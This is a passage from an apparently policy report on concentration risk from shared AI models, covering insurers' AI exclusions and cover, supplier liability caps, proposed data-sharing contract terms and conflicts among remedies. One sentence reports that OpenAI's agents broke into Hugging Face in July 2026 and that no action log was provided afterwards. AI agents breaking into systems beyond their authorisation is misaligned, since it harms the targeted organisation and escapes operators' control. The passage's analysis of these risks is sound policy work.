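Insurers mostly took this blunt approach in 2025 and 2026. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the American policy institute CSIS, reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. State regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. A standard exclusion for generative AI took effect on 1 January 2026. The broadest version removes coverage for injury, property damage and claims such as defamation from general liability policies, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed excluding any claim that involved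 "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

These exclusions apply equally to a company with an unusual model and one that shares its model with thousands of others. Chubb addresses accumulation more directly by covering some AI incidents but excluding those that could affect many customers at once.

A few insurers, by contrast, offer AI cover. In June 2026, CFC added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy, and specialist firms offer limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer. AXA XL's AI cover applies to companies that develop or deploy their own generative models but not to those that use services such as ChatGPT. This may unintentionally reward companies for avoiding shared models. The Geneva Association, an insurance research body, describes experiments with policies that pay a fixed sum when a specified AI failure occurs.

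Existing insurance does not come close to covering a major failure. OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million in October 2025. A year later, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed the insurance available, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). In November, Aon warned that failures at major technology providers could cause systemic losses for insurers, according to *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses* (Visavadia, 2026).

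The strongest objection to relying on insurers is that competition rewards those that ignore accumulation. An insurer that charged $10,150 for the shared model would take customers from one that charged $60,000, and would have a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim. Something similar happened with cyber insurance. In a 2025 study discussed by CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and rarely enforced serious security requirements.

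CSIS replies that cyber insurers never had the means to check customers' security or pool records of incidents, and that governments can provide both for AI. Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance, are more positive about cyber insurance's record. They cite a German survey in which insured companies' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250%. But companies that buy insurance may have been more careful to begin with. Better data also wouldn't stop an insurer from gambling that a once-a-century loss won't happen, so regulators would have to require insurers to hold enough capital to pay for one.

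CSIS also wants Congress to prepare a government backstop for losses too large for private insurers, as it did for nuclear accidents and terrorism. A backstop could keep insurance available after a disaster. But if the government charged nothing for it, insurers could stop charging extra for shared models, removing the reason to avoid them.

### Terms for sharing data

Contracts for AI services currently protect the supplier. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and that other leading developers offer similar terms. Under these terms, a bank that pays $200,000 a year and loses $5 million through the supplier's mistake could recover at most $200,000.

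A safer agreement for a shared feed would contain four terms, which combine ideas from several fields. Trout and colleagues want insurers to require some of the records it would need, including where data came from and which version of a system was running.

- **Recorded origins.** Every entry carries its source and time, so the feed's operator can withdraw everything that came from one faulty laboratory.
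- **Notice of faults.** Anyone who finds an error tells the operator, which must warn all subscribers within a fixed time and list the affected entries.
- **A right to disconnect.** A subscriber can stop using the feed at once, without a penalty and without losing the data it already has.
- **A tested way to operate alone.** Each subscriber regularly works for a day without the feed and reports the results.

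To estimate the value of notifying other banks, suppose a bad entry reaches fifty banks and one finds it after two hours. If the other 49 take ten hours on average to find it themselves, the banks spend a total of 492 hours acting on the error. If a warning reaches the others one hour after the first bank finds the error, the total is 149 hours.

The parties need to agree on these terms before anything goes wrong. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face asked for a full log of the agents' actions. It had no contract with OpenAI, and CSIS reported in September that OpenAI had not agreed to the request.

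The main obstacle is customers' weak bargaining power. Even large companies accept terms from AI developers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because there are only a few leading developers to choose from. A single hospital has little chance of negotiating a right to disconnect, but a group of hospitals that contributes the data for a feed has more leverage, because the feed is worthless without their data. Regulators or insurers could insist on protective terms for purchased models.

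Suppliers may also hide faults if admitting them leads to lawsuits. CSIS proposes a federal database of AI incidents modelled on the American aviation system, which lets pilots and others report safety problems in confidence. That could help everyone learn from a fault, but anonymous reports published months later can't replace an immediate warning to subscribers.

If a warning leads banks to disconnect all at once, they may overload the same backup supplier. The agreement should therefore let banks block the bad entries without leaving the feed, and the tested alternative should run on each bank's own records.

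### What each proposal addresses, and where they conflict

| Proposal | Chance of a common fault | Reach of the fault | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation audits | Lower, if suppliers correct the shared errors | Easier to predict | Little effect |
| Limits on reliance | Little effect on faults that all models share | Smaller, if the models really differ | Easier, if the other models have spare capacity |
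| Joint drills | Little effect | Smaller, if staff notice sooner | Faster |
| Insurance | Lower, if discounts reward safer systems | Smaller, if premiums reflect shared dependence | Pays for losses but doesn't restore service |
| Data-sharing terms | Slightly lower, through better records | Smaller, through notice and disconnection | Faster, through practice at working alone |

Audits can reduce diversity among AI systems. Trout and colleagues want insurers to reward companies that meet common AI safety standards, citing the electrical standards that insurers helped create from 1894. A common standard raises the quality of the worst systems. But if it prescribes one method of filtering dangerous instructions, an attacker who defeats that method can attack every certified system. Developers who adjust their models to pass the same audit may also make them more alike. Standards can reduce this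 risk by specifying the result but not the method, and examiners can keep changing the test cases.

Limits on reliance can also conflict with pooling data. If a cap splits one fraud-detection network into four, each has only a quarter of the evidence unless they share their warnings, which would also spread the false ones.

Insurance exclusions can discourage companies from keeping good records. An insurer that excludes failures of a supplier's model needs detailed logs to prove that the model caused the loss, but a policyholder that keeps those logs could lose its claim. Insurers can require logs as a condition of cover, but they may also need to pay part of the loss when the supplier is at fault, so that policyholders benefit from recording what happened.
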